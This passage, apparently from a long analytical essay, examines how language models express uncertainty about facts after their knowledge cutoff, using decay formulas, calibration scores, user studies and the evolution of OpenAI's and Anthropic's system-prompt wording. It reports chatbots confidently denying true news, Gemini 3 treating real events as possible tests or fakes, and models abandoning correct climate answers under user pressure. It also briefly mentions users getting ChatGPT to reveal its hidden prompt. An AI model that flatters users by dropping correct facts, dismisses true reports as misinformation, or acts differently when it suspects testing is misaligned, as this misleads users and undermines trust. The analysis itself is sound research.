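The second factor is the chance that a fact still holds after time $t$, which is 1 minus the chance of a change that Elbadry and colleagues calculated. If we divide the period into $n$ short steps, each with a chance $rt/n$ of a change, the probability that the fact still holds after all of them is $(1 - rt/n)^n$, which approaches $e^{-rt}$ as the steps get shorter.

Countries almost never leave the EU, so for the question about Britain $r$ is tiny and $e^{-rt}$ is close to 1. Nearly all the risk of error came from $a$, but a warning about the cutoff covers only $e^{-rt}$.

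The formula assumes that changes happen at random and are equally likely on any day. It doesn't account for how long the present situation has lasted or for scheduled events. Using it requires a value for $r$, which usually has to come from similar cases, and today's date to calculate $t$.

These assumptions suit the chief executive of an ordinary company fairly well. They fail for elected leaders, who usually keep their posts until a scheduled election and may then lose them. The model then has to account for whether an election has passed and, if so, how likely the leader was to stay in office. For facts about whether someone is still alive, $r$ isn't constant because the risk of death rises with age.

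### Three questions from January 2023

Our example is a model with a cutoff at the end of September 2021 and access to the current date, mid-January 2023, so $t$ is about 1.29 years. We assume that it was right about each fact at the cutoff, so $a = 1$.

**At what temperature does water boil?** Here $r$ is zero, and the answer needs no caveat about dates. Altitude is the useful qualification, because water boils at 100 °C at sea level and at a lower temperature in the mountains.

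**Who is the British monarch?** Elizabeth II was 95 at the cutoff and would turn 96 in April 2022. In the Office for National Statistics' *National Life Tables, UK*, which cover 2018–20, the death rate for women is about 0.26 a year at 95 and 0.29 at 96. She would have spent about 0.56 years of the period at the first rate and 0.74 at the second, so the chance that she was still alive was

$$e^{-(0.26 \times 0.56 \,+\, 0.29 \times 0.74)} \approx 0.70.$$

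This estimate is only a starting point, because the table covers all women in the UK, and the Queen had excellent medical care and a mother who lived to 101. On the other hand, the table leaves out the small chance that she would abdicate. But the estimate is far better than one based on the history of the throne, which had not changed hands for nearly 70 years. Even at one change every 70 years, the formula would have put the chance that she was still queen at 98 per cent.

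**Who is the president of Brazil?** The presidency changed hands seven times between the return of civilian rule in March 1985 and the cutoff, or about 0.19 times a year. At that rate, Jair Bolsonaro has a 78 per cent chance of still being president, but the estimate is misleading because it assumes that his chance falls smoothly over time. Brazil was due to vote in October 2022, and the next term would start on 1 January 2023. Bolsonaro was almost certain to still be president on 31 December, but whether he would be president the next day depended on the election.

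In September 2021 Bolsonaro trailed Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva in the polls, but all three earlier presidents who had sought a second consecutive term had won it. Without hindsight, an even chance of Bolsonaro's re-election seems a fair estimate.

| Question | Poor answer | Good answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boiling point of water | "As of my knowledge cutoff in September 2021, water boils at 100 °C. This may have changed." | "100 °C at sea level, and a few degrees lower at high altitude." |
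| British monarch | "Elizabeth II. Please note that my knowledge ends in September 2021." | "Probably still Elizabeth II, but she was 95 when my information ends in September 2021. There's roughly a 30 per cent chance that Charles is now king." |
| President of Brazil | "Jair Bolsonaro is the president of Brazil, as of my last update." | "I don't know. Jair Bolsonaro was president in September 2021, but Brazil was due to hold an election in October 2022, and the winner would have taken office on 1 January. Check who won." |

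The poor answers about the monarch and the president resemble those ChatGPT gave its testers that winter. They aren't dishonest, but they leave the reader to work out that a 95-year-old may have died or that an election has taken place. The good answers explain the reason for the doubt, so the reader also learns what to look up. Refusing to discuss current events at all would have been poor too, because the model could have given the date of Brazil's election.

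### Does varied confidence score better?

The Brier score measures how well stated probabilities match what happened. For one answer it is

$$(p - o)^2,$$

where $p$ is the stated probability that the answer is right and $o$ is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better.

Suppose the model answers with "100 °C", "Elizabeth II" and "Bolsonaro" and gives each the probability worked out above. The average of those probabilities is 73 per cent, so compare it with a model that gives the same answers and claims 73 per cent confidence in every one:

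| Answer | Varied confidence | Correct in January 2023? | Score, varied | Score, always 73% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 °C | 100% | Yes | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Elizabeth II | 70% | No | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Bolsonaro | 50% | No | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Average | 73% | | 0.25 | 0.38 |

Three answers prove little, and both uncertain ones happened to be wrong. With hindsight, a flat 33 per cent would have scored 0.22 and beaten them both. The fair comparison is between the scores one would expect beforehand. If an answer's true chance of being right is $p$, a model that states a flat confidence $c$ should expect a score of

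$$p(1-p) + (p-c)^2.$$

If a model states $p$ as its confidence, only the first term remains. The second term is the added penalty for giving every answer the same confidence, $c$, and it is zero only when $p$ equals $c$. For these three answers, the expected average penalty is 0.15 with varied confidence and 0.20 with a flat 73 per cent.

This depends on the model's probabilities being right, and they may not be. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether GPT-4.1 could work out which of 24 puzzle pieces a person was describing. It chose correctly 53.4 per cent of the time. The probabilities it gave to its own chosen words averaged 97 per cent, with a Brier score of 0.439. When the researchers separately asked the model for its confidence, the average fell to 55 per cent and the Brier score to 0.253.

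That is a large improvement, yet a model that claimed 53 per cent confidence every time would have scored about 0.249. GPT-4.1's varied confidence was slightly worse than a single well-chosen number because it only loosely tracked which choices were right. (Choosing that number does require knowing the model's overall accuracy.)

### What caveats do to readers

Poelitz and colleagues also tested whether expressions of doubt help people catch errors. They showed 210 participants recorded conversations from the puzzle, each ending in a move by the model, and asked whether they would accept the move. Only about 36 per cent of the moves were correct, and most participants could not see the board. These are the results for the groups that relied on the model's messages:

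| What the model's message contained | Accepted wrong moves | Accepted correct moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The original text | 78% | 79% |
| A precise description of the chosen piece as well | 57% | 79% |
| The description, plus doubt on about half of the wrong moves | 36% | 74% |
| The description, plus doubt wherever the model's own estimate was uncertain | 50% | 60% |

When doubt was attached only to wrong moves, participants caught errors about as well as another group who could see the board. But the researchers placed the doubt using the answer key, which no chatbot can do. Doubt based on the model's own estimate was also attached to correct moves, and acceptance of those fell from 87 to 49 per cent. Acceptance of the wrong moves it failed to flag rose from 56 to 62 per cent. That rise may be noise, but we would expect it if readers take the absence of a warning as reassurance. Overall,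 this group did not differ significantly from the one that got only the description.

The precise description included no statement of doubt, but it still cut the acceptance of wrong moves by 21 percentage points because participants could compare it with what they had asked for. "Bolsonaro was president in September 2021" helps in a similar way, since anyone who remembers the 2022 election can see that the information is out of date.

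Smyth (2024) reports in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that users overestimated the accuracy of a model's standard explanations, and that longer explanations made users more confident even when the explanations were no more accurate. When the wording reflected the model's internal confidence, users' trust came closer to the model's accuracy, and they were better able to tell right answers from wrong ones.

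These are all controlled experiments, and *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) warns that everyday conversations are much messier settings for such cues. None tested caveats about knowledge cutoffs.

Caveats have drawbacks that are easier to see than to measure, and one is clutter. In the forum thread *Knowledge cutoff date of September 2021*, a user compared two replies about plug-in hybrid cars. The earlier one named models and gave their electric range, such as 24 miles for a Mitsubishi Outlander. The later one opened with 28 words about being an AI language model with a September 2021 cutoff. Some caution made sense, because a newer car might have topped the list. But the range of a car already on sale would not have changed, so a short remark about newer models would have been enough.

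Readers may also stop noticing a warning they see all the time. *Caveat Lector* (2024), an article on language models in legal practice, assumes that most users will ignore the small notice under ChatGPT's text box that it can make mistakes, which is a plausible opinion. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, tried to test the idea by showing 52 people short pieces of advice with disclaimers in different places, and found no significant effect of placement. The measure was shaky, though, because on a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 even when there was no disclaimer, compared with 3.40 when it was in bold. Some participants took the AI disclaimers as a sign of honesty, which made them trust the text more.

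*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence of lost trust. In the study, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, and most also saw answers from a supposed AI search engine, half of which were wrong. People who saw "I'm not sure, but…" on half the answers were less willing to use the system than people who saw no hedges (2.91 against 3.25 on a five-point scale). Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but…" did not have this effect. A few participants thought the system hedged to avoid blame if it was wrong.

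Explaining the doubt might reduce that suspicion. Participants in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) complained that they couldn't tell how a system had arrived at its uncertainty figures, and one participant in *U-Lens* (2026) suggested that a model could explain why it was uncertain. Others in that study wanted the least certain parts shown first, or only those parts marked. Participants mostly turned to web search for names, dates and numbers, so a caveat that identifies the doubtful name at least gives them something to search for.

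### The case for the same warning everywhere

The experiment by Kim and colleagues is also an argument for indiscriminate caution. They placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was right. Even so, participants who saw first-person hedges got 72.8 per cent of the questions right, and those who saw none got 63.9 per cent. Participants could consult other sources, and they more often reported searching the internet when an answer was hedged.

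But the system was wrong half the time, which makes almost any caution worthwhile. Among people who saw first-person hedges, a hedge on a wrong answer raised the share who got the question right from 43.6 to 52.0 per cent. On a correct answer, it lowered the share from 92.2 to 89.2 per cent. If those effects stayed the same at other levels of accuracy, random hedges would help only while

$$8.4\,(1-A) > 3.0\,A,$$

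where $A$ is the share of the system's answers that are correct. The two sides balance at about 74 per cent. A system that was right 95 per cent of the time would do slight harm by hedging at random. With the impersonal wording, the break-even point is about 57 per cent. These figures come from an exploratory analysis and are rough, but they suggest that blanket caution becomes less useful as a system gets better.

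Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a uniform disclaimer. Their 400 participants answered difficult logic questions and estimated the number of beans or sweets in a jar, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. One group saw the same sentence after every piece of advice, reminding them to verify it and adapt it to the problem. Another saw the model's less certain words highlighted in red or pink.

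On the logic questions, the fixed reminder raised the share of good advice that people followed from 66 to 71 per cent and lowered the share of bad advice from 56 to 44 per cent. Highlighting lowered the share of bad advice further, to 38 per cent, but it also lowered the share of good advice to 52 per cent. Only the reminder significantly improved the ratio between the two shares.

A reminder that is worded the same way every time can't show which advice is bad. It probably made people reread the argument, where they could find the flaw themselves. The jar results fit this explanation, because participants couldn't check a count by thinking harder, and the reminder did not significantly improve the ratio. Questions about recent events are more like the jars. Rereading would not reveal that the Queen had died, so a reminder helps only if it gets the reader to check another source or recall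 the news.

The result could also be due to chance, since it was the only one of twelve such comparisons to reach significance. Each participant answered only four questions, too few to get tired of the reminder. Bo and colleagues warn that a fixed disclaimer may stop working with long use.

A better argument for uniform warnings is that models are bad at choosing which answers to doubt. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews studies in which models rarely hedged and reported confidence averaging 94 per cent however good or bad their explanations were. If a model can't place its caveats well, a general warning at least avoids suggesting that answers without a caveat are safe. The warning also doesn't have to appear in every reply. OpenAI describes the knowledge cutoff on a help page, alongside its advice to verify important information.

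But a model can judge which facts may be out of date without relying on its confidence. In Elbadry and colleagues' tests, past changes and elapsed time were a better guide than confidence. The Queen's age and the date of Brazil's next election were public knowledge before September 2021, so a model could have used them to decide which answers needed a caveat, without any insight into its own weights.

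## What do developers tell their models to say about their cutoffs?

A developer can ask a model to doubt the answers that deserve doubt, usually in the system prompt. OpenAI's known prompts for ChatGPT give the model its knowledge cutoff and the current date, but no instructions for using them. Anthropic tells Claude explicitly what to do, and has reworded the instructions many times since 2024.

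### Two dates from OpenAI

In the first days of December 2022, users got ChatGPT to repeat its prompt, which contained a knowledge cutoff of September 2021, the day's date and a note that browsing was disabled. That note may be why ChatGPT mentioned its lack of internet access when it refused to discuss FTX with Alan Murray that month.

OpenAI was still using the two dates fourteen months later. *ChatGPT base prompt* (webchick, 2024) records what ChatGPT returned on 7 February when asked to repeat everything from the words "You are ChatGPT". Lines near the top gave the knowledge cutoff as 2023-04 and the current date as 2024-02-07. The text is probably genuine, though a model can make up a prompt when asked for one, because the current date was right and April 2023 is the cutoff OpenAI stated for GPT-4 Turbo.

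A model can work out from those two lines that it is missing about nine months of news. The prompt had no instructions on which answers this gap should affect or how to express the doubt. ChatGPT could search the web by then, and the prompt had instructions to do so for current events and real-time information such as sports scores, for any term the model didn't recognise (because "it might be new"), and whenever the user asked.

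The unfamiliar-term condition is clever because a model can apply it without any information from after its cutoff, but it can't catch outdated facts. For example, "Who is the president of Brazil?" contains no unfamiliar words, and a model that is confident in the old answer may not treat it as a question about current events.

The cutoff line seems to have lasted. The wrong cutoff that dmarkin found in GPT-5.4's hidden prompt in 2026 had the same year-and-month form.

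OpenAI describes the behaviour it wants in more detail in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should act. The first edition, from May 2024, ranks five outcomes from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

Most of the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined would give one mark to the first two outcomes and another to the last three. OpenAI's ranking rewards a model for hedging when it is wrong but penalizes it a little for hedging when it is right, so adding a caveat to every answer is not the best policy.

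The ranking has no numbers attached. Suppose the five outcomes are worth 1, 0.8, 0, −0.5 and −3 points, and the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right. A hedged answer then beats silence when

$$0.8\,p > 0.5\,(1-p),$$

which means $p$ above about 0.38. A confident answer beats a hedged one when

$$p - 3(1-p) > 0.8\,p - 0.5\,(1-p),$$

or $p$ above about 0.93. With these values, the model from January 2023 should state the boiling point of water plainly and hedge on both Elizabeth II (70 per cent) and Bolsonaro (50 per cent). Other values would move the thresholds.

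The ranking doesn't clearly cover answers like "Bolsonaro was president in September 2021", which is true whoever won the election. Anthropic's prompts rely heavily on answers of this kind.

### How Anthropic's wording changed

In March 2024, Amanda Askell, a researcher at Anthropic, explained the Claude 3 system prompt on Twitter, as Willison (2024) reported in *The Claude 3 system prompt, explained*. Anthropic first published its prompts officially that August, when it added its chat prompts to its documentation and promised to keep them up to date, according to Willison (2024) in *Anthropic Release Notes*.

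The earliest prompts are from 12 July 2024. In *Claude Opus 3 시스템 프롬프트* (2024), Anthropic gives the model's cutoff as August 2023 and asks it to answer as a highly informed person from that month would if they were talking to someone from the current date. (Anthropic translates the titles of these pages but leaves the prompts in English.) The same idea takes up about a third of the roughly 110-word prompt in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Haiku 3* (2024).

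The comparison with a person is probably meant to get the model to reason as if its knowledge ends in one month and the present is another. Someone who read the news carefully until August 2023, then spent fifteen months at a remote research station, would return in mid-November 2024 knowing that the United States had just held a presidential election and that they couldn't name the winner. They wouldn't insist that it was still 2023, as Bing insisted that it was 2022, and they wouldn't refuse to discuss the election. The model still has to estimate for itself what may have changed.

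The Claude 3 Opus prompt also has a rule about hallucination. Claude should add a warning when it gives precise details about something so obscure that the internet is unlikely to mention it more than once or twice, but not when the information probably appears online many times. This is a sensible guard against confabulation, and it anticipates Kalai and colleagues' result about facts that appear only once in the training text. The rule doesn't catch stale facts, such as the name of a president who has since left office, because the web can repeat them thousands of times, so only the prompt's sentence about August 2023 covers them.

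The table shows the main changes since then. The prompts for Claude Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 come from a late 2025 edition of Anthropic's documentation.

| Model and date of prompt | What the instructions added |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 3, July 2024 | Answer as a well-informed person of August 2023 would |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, between July and October 2024 | Never call later events unverified or rumours |
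| Claude Sonnet 3.5, October 2024 | Don't imply that they are inaccurate, and discuss them without confirming or denying them |
| Claude Haiku 3.5, October 2024 | Don't answer with certainty about later events, and keep caveats to one sentence |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, 2025 | Warn of possible hallucination about very recent events |
| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Give the last known position on elected officials and add that it may have changed |
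| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2025 | Search the web without asking for permission |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Admit to not knowing a name or figure instead of guessing |

The pages mark some of the changes but don't give reasons for them, so we can only infer what each was meant to fix. It seems safe to assume that a company mostly forbids things it has seen its models do. It is less safe to assume that when a company drops a rule, its models no longer need it. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, noticed that Anthropic had dropped a rule against words such as "genuinely" and presumed that the new model no longer overused them, but the rule was back less than five months later in the Fable 5.1 prompt.

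### From rumours to officeholders

On that assumption, the middle version of the Sonnet 3.5 prompt suggests that when a user mentioned something that happened after April 2024, the model's cutoff, Claude had been replying that the story was unverified. A model with no information from after April can't have seen the story, whether it is true or false, so the story's absence from its training data isn't evidence either way. Anthropic's first fix was to have Claude give its cutoff without further comment.

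In the 22 October version of *System-Prompts für Claude Sonnet 3.5* (2024), Anthropic also instructs Claude not to imply that events after its cutoff are inaccurate or only "allegedly happened", which suggests that the earlier fix hadn't stopped Claude from casting doubt on them in other ways. Under a longer passage near the end, Claude may discuss such events and ask about them, but should not confirm or deny that they took place or repeat its cutoff. It should refer users to better sources on important news and should not speculate about current events, especially "ongoing elections".

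The date strongly suggests the motive, because the United States was to vote two weeks later and millions of people would soon be mentioning a result that Claude had never seen. A chatbot that called the winner's victory an allegation would have embarrassed Anthropic badly. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 3.5 시스템 프롬프트* (2024), which has the same date, also uses elections as its example.

The Haiku prompt also told Claude not to mention its cutoff or its possible mistakes unless they were relevant, to avoid mentioning both in the same reply, and to keep caveats to one sentence at most. These rules look like a response to the kind of boilerplate that the ChatGPT user had complained about in the answer on hybrid cars. The length limit forces the model to choose what to warn about, though it doesn't ensure that the warning appears in the answers that need it.

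Training text thinly covers events from just before the cutoff, and Anthropic addressed these in a later prompt for Haiku 3.5, for chats with images. It listed the election of Donald Trump, the 2024 baseball World Series and AI news from late 2024, and asked Claude to answer but to add that its information might be limited. (This prompt gives the cutoff as the start of December 2024, while the text-only prompt for the same model gives July.) Sonnet 3.7's prompt adds very recent events and research to the obscure topics that call for a hallucination warning. From Opus 4 onwards, the prompts instead give a "reliable" cutoff. For several models this was earlier than the end of the training data, so the last few months needed less special treatment.

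Opus 4's prompt was also the first in the table with a rule about outdated facts. When a user asks about current news, such as who holds an elected office, Claude should give the most recent information it has and add that things may have changed. That would have improved ChatGPT's answers about Bolsonaro and the Queen. The same prompt also tells Claude to neither agree with nor deny claims about events after its cutoff, which causes problems when the user is right.

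Sonnet 4.5's prompt replaced much of this with web search. Anthropic told Claude to take particular care to search when a question is about a "binary" event, such as a death, an election or an appointment. That priority is sensible, because a year-old estimate of a country's population is still roughly right, while naming a former president as the current one is wrong. Anthropic also warned Claude against reading too much into search results or a lack of them, presumably because a failed search can look like proof that nothing happened. In the prompt for Haiku 4.5, from the same autumn, Anthropic kept the older rules and told Claude to suggest that the user turn search on.

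### The 2026 wording

Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) devotes about 215 words to the cutoff, nearly twice the length of the entire Haiku 3 prompt. It keeps the comparison with a well-informed person, now set in June 2026. The prompt instructs Claude to give its latest information on current officeholders and other news, note that it may be outdated, and point to web search. Claude should mention the cutoff only when relevant.

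In the Opus 4 prompt, Claude "can't know either way" about events after its cutoff. The Fable 5.1 prompt softens this to "often" can't, which allows for scattered later facts like the ones ChatGPT had about Elon Musk and Twitter. This small change may reflect experience with models that know more than their cutoff suggests.

Other additions deal with confabulation. When Claude gives a web address, figure, name or fact it can't verify, it should say so, and if it has no real basis for one, it should say that it doesn't know. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) lacks these sentences in the version of 9 November, the day the company released Fable 5.2. Its cutoff paragraph is otherwise nearly identical, with May in place of June.

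In both prompts, the paragraph on the cutoff ends by instructing Claude to tell the user "wherever its knowledge could be superseded" and direct them to web search. Almost any fact about the present could be superseded, so a model that took this literally would put a warning on nearly every answer, even one about the range of a car already on sale. Elsewhere in the prompts, Anthropic asks for brief caveats and for mentions of the cutoff only when it matters, so the model has to balance these instructions.

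Of the three questions from January 2023, the 2026 wording should produce a plain answer to the one about boiling water. For the monarch and the president, the officeholder rule would produce a name, a note that it might be outdated and a suggestion to search. Those answers would be better than the ones ChatGPT gave, but the note would be the same for a 95-year-old queen as for a 45-year-old prime minister who took office the month before the cutoff. The rule doesn't require the model to explain why it is unsure or say how unsure it is. A well-informed person would do both, so the oldest sentence in the prompt, which tells the model to answer like one, may still be the most useful.

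Users can switch from one Claude model to another mid-conversation, so the new model may see a transcript in which "Claude" has already given a different cutoff. Without a warning, it might contradict the earlier message or adopt a cutoff that isn't its own. In the Fable 5.1 prompt, Anthropic warns the model that such earlier statements may be accurate. In May 2026 Anthropic added the same warning to the Claude Opus 3 prompt, which it otherwise left as it was in 2024.

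### Facts written into the prompt

A developer can also put a fact in the prompt. From Opus 4 to Opus 4.6, Anthropic's prompts stated that Donald Trump had beaten Kamala Harris and was the current president, inaugurated on 20 January 2025. Anthropic told Claude to mention this only when it was relevant.

The fact predates both models' cutoffs. Opus 4's reliable cutoff was the end of January 2025, days after the inauguration, and Opus 4.6's was May 2025. Willison explains that without the sentence, Opus 4.6 would deny that Trump was president, because its training data had limited coverage of the period and included reports that Trump falsely claimed to have won in 2020. He doesn't describe a test, but the explanation fits what Dhingra and colleagues found about averaging. The training text contained four years of articles that called Joe Biden the president, many of which debunked claims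 that Trump had won, and only a few months of articles about Trump's second term.

Anthropic dropped the sentence with Opus 4.7, which has a reliable cutoff of January 2026. By then, news outlets had been describing Trump as the president for a year, so the sentence was presumably no longer needed.

The second example does concern events after the cutoff. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a version for approved organisations, on 9 June 2026. Three days later it suspended access to both models to comply with US export controls. The Department of Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and access resumed the next day. Opus 5's knowledge ends in May, so it could not have learned any of this in training.

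The notice in the Opus 5 prompt gives these dates and instructs Claude to confirm the events and not to deny that the suspension happened. Willison thinks the notice is meant to prevent incorrect answers about the episode. It is an exception to the prompt's rule that Claude shouldn't confirm events after its cutoff that it can't verify.

The notice also states that Claude knows about the events only from the notice itself, and that things may have developed since. This is a good way to insert a fact because Claude can pass on the source along with it, whereas ChatGPT had no record of where its knowledge of Musk came from. The sentence about Trump, by contrast, called him the "current" president without giving a date. If he had left office, that sentence would have been wrong until somebody edited the prompt.

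Most of the later facts in the prompts concern Anthropic's own products. A model finishes pretraining before its developer announces it, so it can't learn from the news when it was released or where it fits in the product range. Older models' prompts are updated too. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* lists Fable 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models as the newest available and places Opus 4.7 in an earlier generation. Product facts are well suited to a system prompt because they are few, users ask about them often, and the company knows at once when they change.

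This approach would not work for the news in general. The notice on export controls takes about 140 words to cover one episode. Elbadry and colleagues' test of outdated knowledge covered 1,342 facts, and notices of that length on all of them would total about 188,000 words. GPT-6 Astra's context window could hold that much, but the model would have to process all of it even to help with an unrelated request, such as a recipe.

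Shorter entries would save space but not the upkeep. If each fact changed once every five years on average, the list would need

$$1{,}342 \times 0.2 \div 52 \approx 5$$

corrections a week, and somebody would have to notice each change. Those facts are also a tiny share of what users ask about. The developer would have to guess in advance which of the rest mattered, and repeat the work for every model with a different cutoff.

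Even a short prompt can go out of date. According to the Opus 5 prompt, safety filters redirect some questions meant for Fable models to Opus 5, and users may find this confusing because "it's very recent!" That sentence was still in the prompt on 9 November, fifteen weeks after Opus 5 came out.

### What the published wording leaves out

xAI began posting the system prompts for its chatbot Grok in May 2025, although Willison wrote in April 2026 that Anthropic was the only major AI company to publish those for its chat products. In its prompt for Grok 3, xAI told the model that its knowledge was continuously updated and had no strict cutoff. That may fairly describe a chatbot that can search the web and posts on X, but it is wrong about the model's weights. Even its successor, Grok 4, had a clear cutoff in the *LLMLagBench* tests. An instruction like xAI's encourages a model to answer as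 if its memory were up to date when it doesn't search.

Anthropic also publishes only some of its prompts. For its current models, it publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. It doesn't publish the versions it uses when search is on, so in those chats the model may get quite different instructions about recent events. The Sonnet 4.5 prompt from 2025, which includes instructions to search for deaths and elections, gives an idea of what a version for search can look like.

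The published prompt also leaves out descriptions of the model's tools. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about a rule he couldn't find in the published prompt, it replied that the core prompt is followed by blocks for whichever features are on, including guidelines for web search and citation. A model's account of its own prompt isn't fully reliable, but this one is consistent with Anthropic's statement that other versions exist.

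A published prompt also shows only how the company wants its model to behave. The rumour rule shows that Anthropic wanted Claude to stop dismissing the news, and Anthropic soon expanded the rule, which suggests that the first version hadn't fully worked. Only testing can show whether Claude follows the current rules.

None of this wording is included when people use Claude through the API, so a business that builds on it has to write any rule about officeholders itself. Claude's training still applies there, and Anthropic uses a document it calls Claude's constitution in that training. Under the January 2026 edition, Claude should hold calibrated beliefs, admit when it doesn't know something, and express neither more nor less confidence than it has. This goal is more ambitious than the officeholder rule because the right degree of doubt differs from answer to answer. It is also harder to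 check, since anyone can see whether a reply about a president includes a note that it may be outdated, but checking calibration takes many answers and a record of which were right.

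## Should a model believe a user who reports an event after its cutoff?

Anthropic's rules about rumours address a common error, in which a chatbot concludes that an event didn't happen because it has no record of it. This inference is often sound for older events. If a user claims that the US president resigned in 2015, a model trained on thousands of news stories from that year can safely disagree, because many of them would have mentioned it. The inference is unsound for events after the cutoff, because the training data wouldn't include reports of them even if they had happened.

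A likelihood ratio makes the difference exact. It compares how probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false. Here the evidence is the missing record:

$$\frac{P(\text{no record} \mid \text{it happened})}{P(\text{no record} \mid \text{it did not happen})}$$

If a reported resignation had happened in 2015, the model would almost certainly have a record of it, so a missing record is strong evidence against the claim. For an event after the cutoff, the model would probably have no record even if the report were true, so a missing record is almost no evidence. The months just before the cutoff fall in between. GPT-4 Turbo answered 47 per cent of Mazur's questions about deaths in March 2023 correctly, which suggests that it lacks a record of about half of them. A missing record from that month should therefore only halve the odds that a reported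 death is real.

### Three denials

On 17 November 2025, the day before Google released Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told the model that the year was 2025, but it kept replying that it was 2024. When he showed it news articles, images and search results, it replied that he had faked them with AI and listed the "dead giveaways", according to a TechCrunch report that BusinessGhana reprinted. Karpathy then noticed that he had forgotten to turn on the Google Search tool. With search on, Gemini 3 found the date, confirmed the headlines he had shown it and apologised. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* gives the same account, but both articles rely on Karpathy's posts on X.

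Gemini 3 rejected the headlines when they came from a user but accepted them when they came from its own search tool. It makes some sense to trust a search tool more than a user, who can paste in anything. But the model shouldn't have needed proof of the year. Google gives its cutoff as January 2025, so it should have expected users to be writing in 2025 or later. Bing failed in a similar way when it argued with a user over Avatar.

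Gemini 3 also seems to have treated the present as unreal during ordinary work. Google shows users summaries of the model's reasoning, and *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* quotes one in which the model, while editing a nonfiction newsletter about AI, treated the text as "a purely fictional scenario". In February 2026, another user found summaries in which Gemini 3 treated real search results as possible satire, a forecasting exercise or a test, even though it had the date and could search. Its final answers were still nearly always reasonable.

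Anyone who has missed a year of news will find some of it strange, so strangeness alone doesn't show that a user's report is a test. A model's suspicion is understandable, though, because developers do test models on invented scenarios, and a model that has seen many of them may come to expect one when the news looks strange.

*Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?* (Earp, 2026) describes a more persuasive denial. Earp had read in the New York Times that María Corina Machado, the Venezuelan opposition leader, had won the prize, and on 6 January 2026 he asked ChatGPT 5.2 why. ChatGPT replied that she had not won it and suggested that he was thinking of the European Parliament's Sakharov Prize, which she had won in 2024. When he pasted in the newspaper's sentence, ChatGPT called it factually wrong and recommended a correction.

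Machado had won the Nobel in October 2025. Earp remembered the headlines, but ChatGPT's answer made him wonder whether both he and the newspaper were mistaken. The denial was more convincing because it included a true detail about the Sakharov Prize.

In the third case, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026, and Wired questioned several chatbots about it within hours. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Marcus reports in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that ChatGPT attributed the "confusion" to sensational headlines and misinformation, while Claude and Google got the news right.

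Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, told Wired that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025" and that claims to the contrary probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. The Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) notes that the date made this answer technically accurate. The answer still implied that somebody had misled the user, and the article warns that such answers could persuade people they have been manipulated.

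Other tests gave mixed results. In a test that Republic World (2026) published on 5 January, ChatGPT rejected the premise, while Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed the capture. The Columbia Journalism Review got a correct answer from ChatGPT the same day. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (In That Howling Infinite, 2026), a blog post from April, reports that ChatGPT was still denying Maduro's fall months later. These cases don't show how often models deny true reports, since few people would write about a chatbot that believed them.

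### Reasons to doubt the user

Gemini 3 was wrong to suspect fakes, but fakes do exist. *After Nicolás Maduro's capture, AI-generated images and videos go viral* (Tuquero, 2026) found that a picture of soldiers escorting Maduro came from an X user who said he had made it with AI. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* identified other fakes by the watermark that Google's AI tools leave. A user could easily have sent a chatbot one of these fakes, and the chatbot would have been right to question the picture without denying the capture.

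Models also accept false claims. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked chatbots about claims circulating online and recorded 39 major errors in five months. It asked models about an AI-generated picture of an aircraft window, supposedly from a Ryanair flight, and most said the picture was real.

Researchers at the Rochester Institute of Technology tested whether models would stick to their own judgements. They had Grok, ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini produce true and false statements and then check them (WXXI News, *RIT researchers find that AI chatbots have a truth problem*, 2026). The researchers then presented the false statements as true. In an example from Stuff (2026), a user claims to love a film scene that doesn't exist. Models often accepted statements they had earlier identified as false, though some resisted much better than others.

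UNESCO and University College London found the same weakness on climate science, in a report they presented at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. The best models answered 88 to 96 per cent of textbook-style questions correctly. The researchers then challenged correct answers from 15 models, first with simple disagreement, then with claims of expertise and finally with made-up evidence. Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026) reports that every model gave way and that some endorsed the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. According to Heath's *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* (2026), accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points when users disagreed.

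About eight in ten of the changed answers changed at the first sign of disagreement, before the researchers had claimed any expertise or offered any evidence. These models abandoned well-established facts for a reason as weak as "I don't think that's right", while Gemini 3 didn't change its answer even when Karpathy gave it good evidence. Training a model simply to trust users more, or less, would fix one of these errors and make the other worse.

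### How far should a report move the model?

In terms of odds, Bayes' rule multiplies the earlier odds by the likelihood ratio of the user's report:

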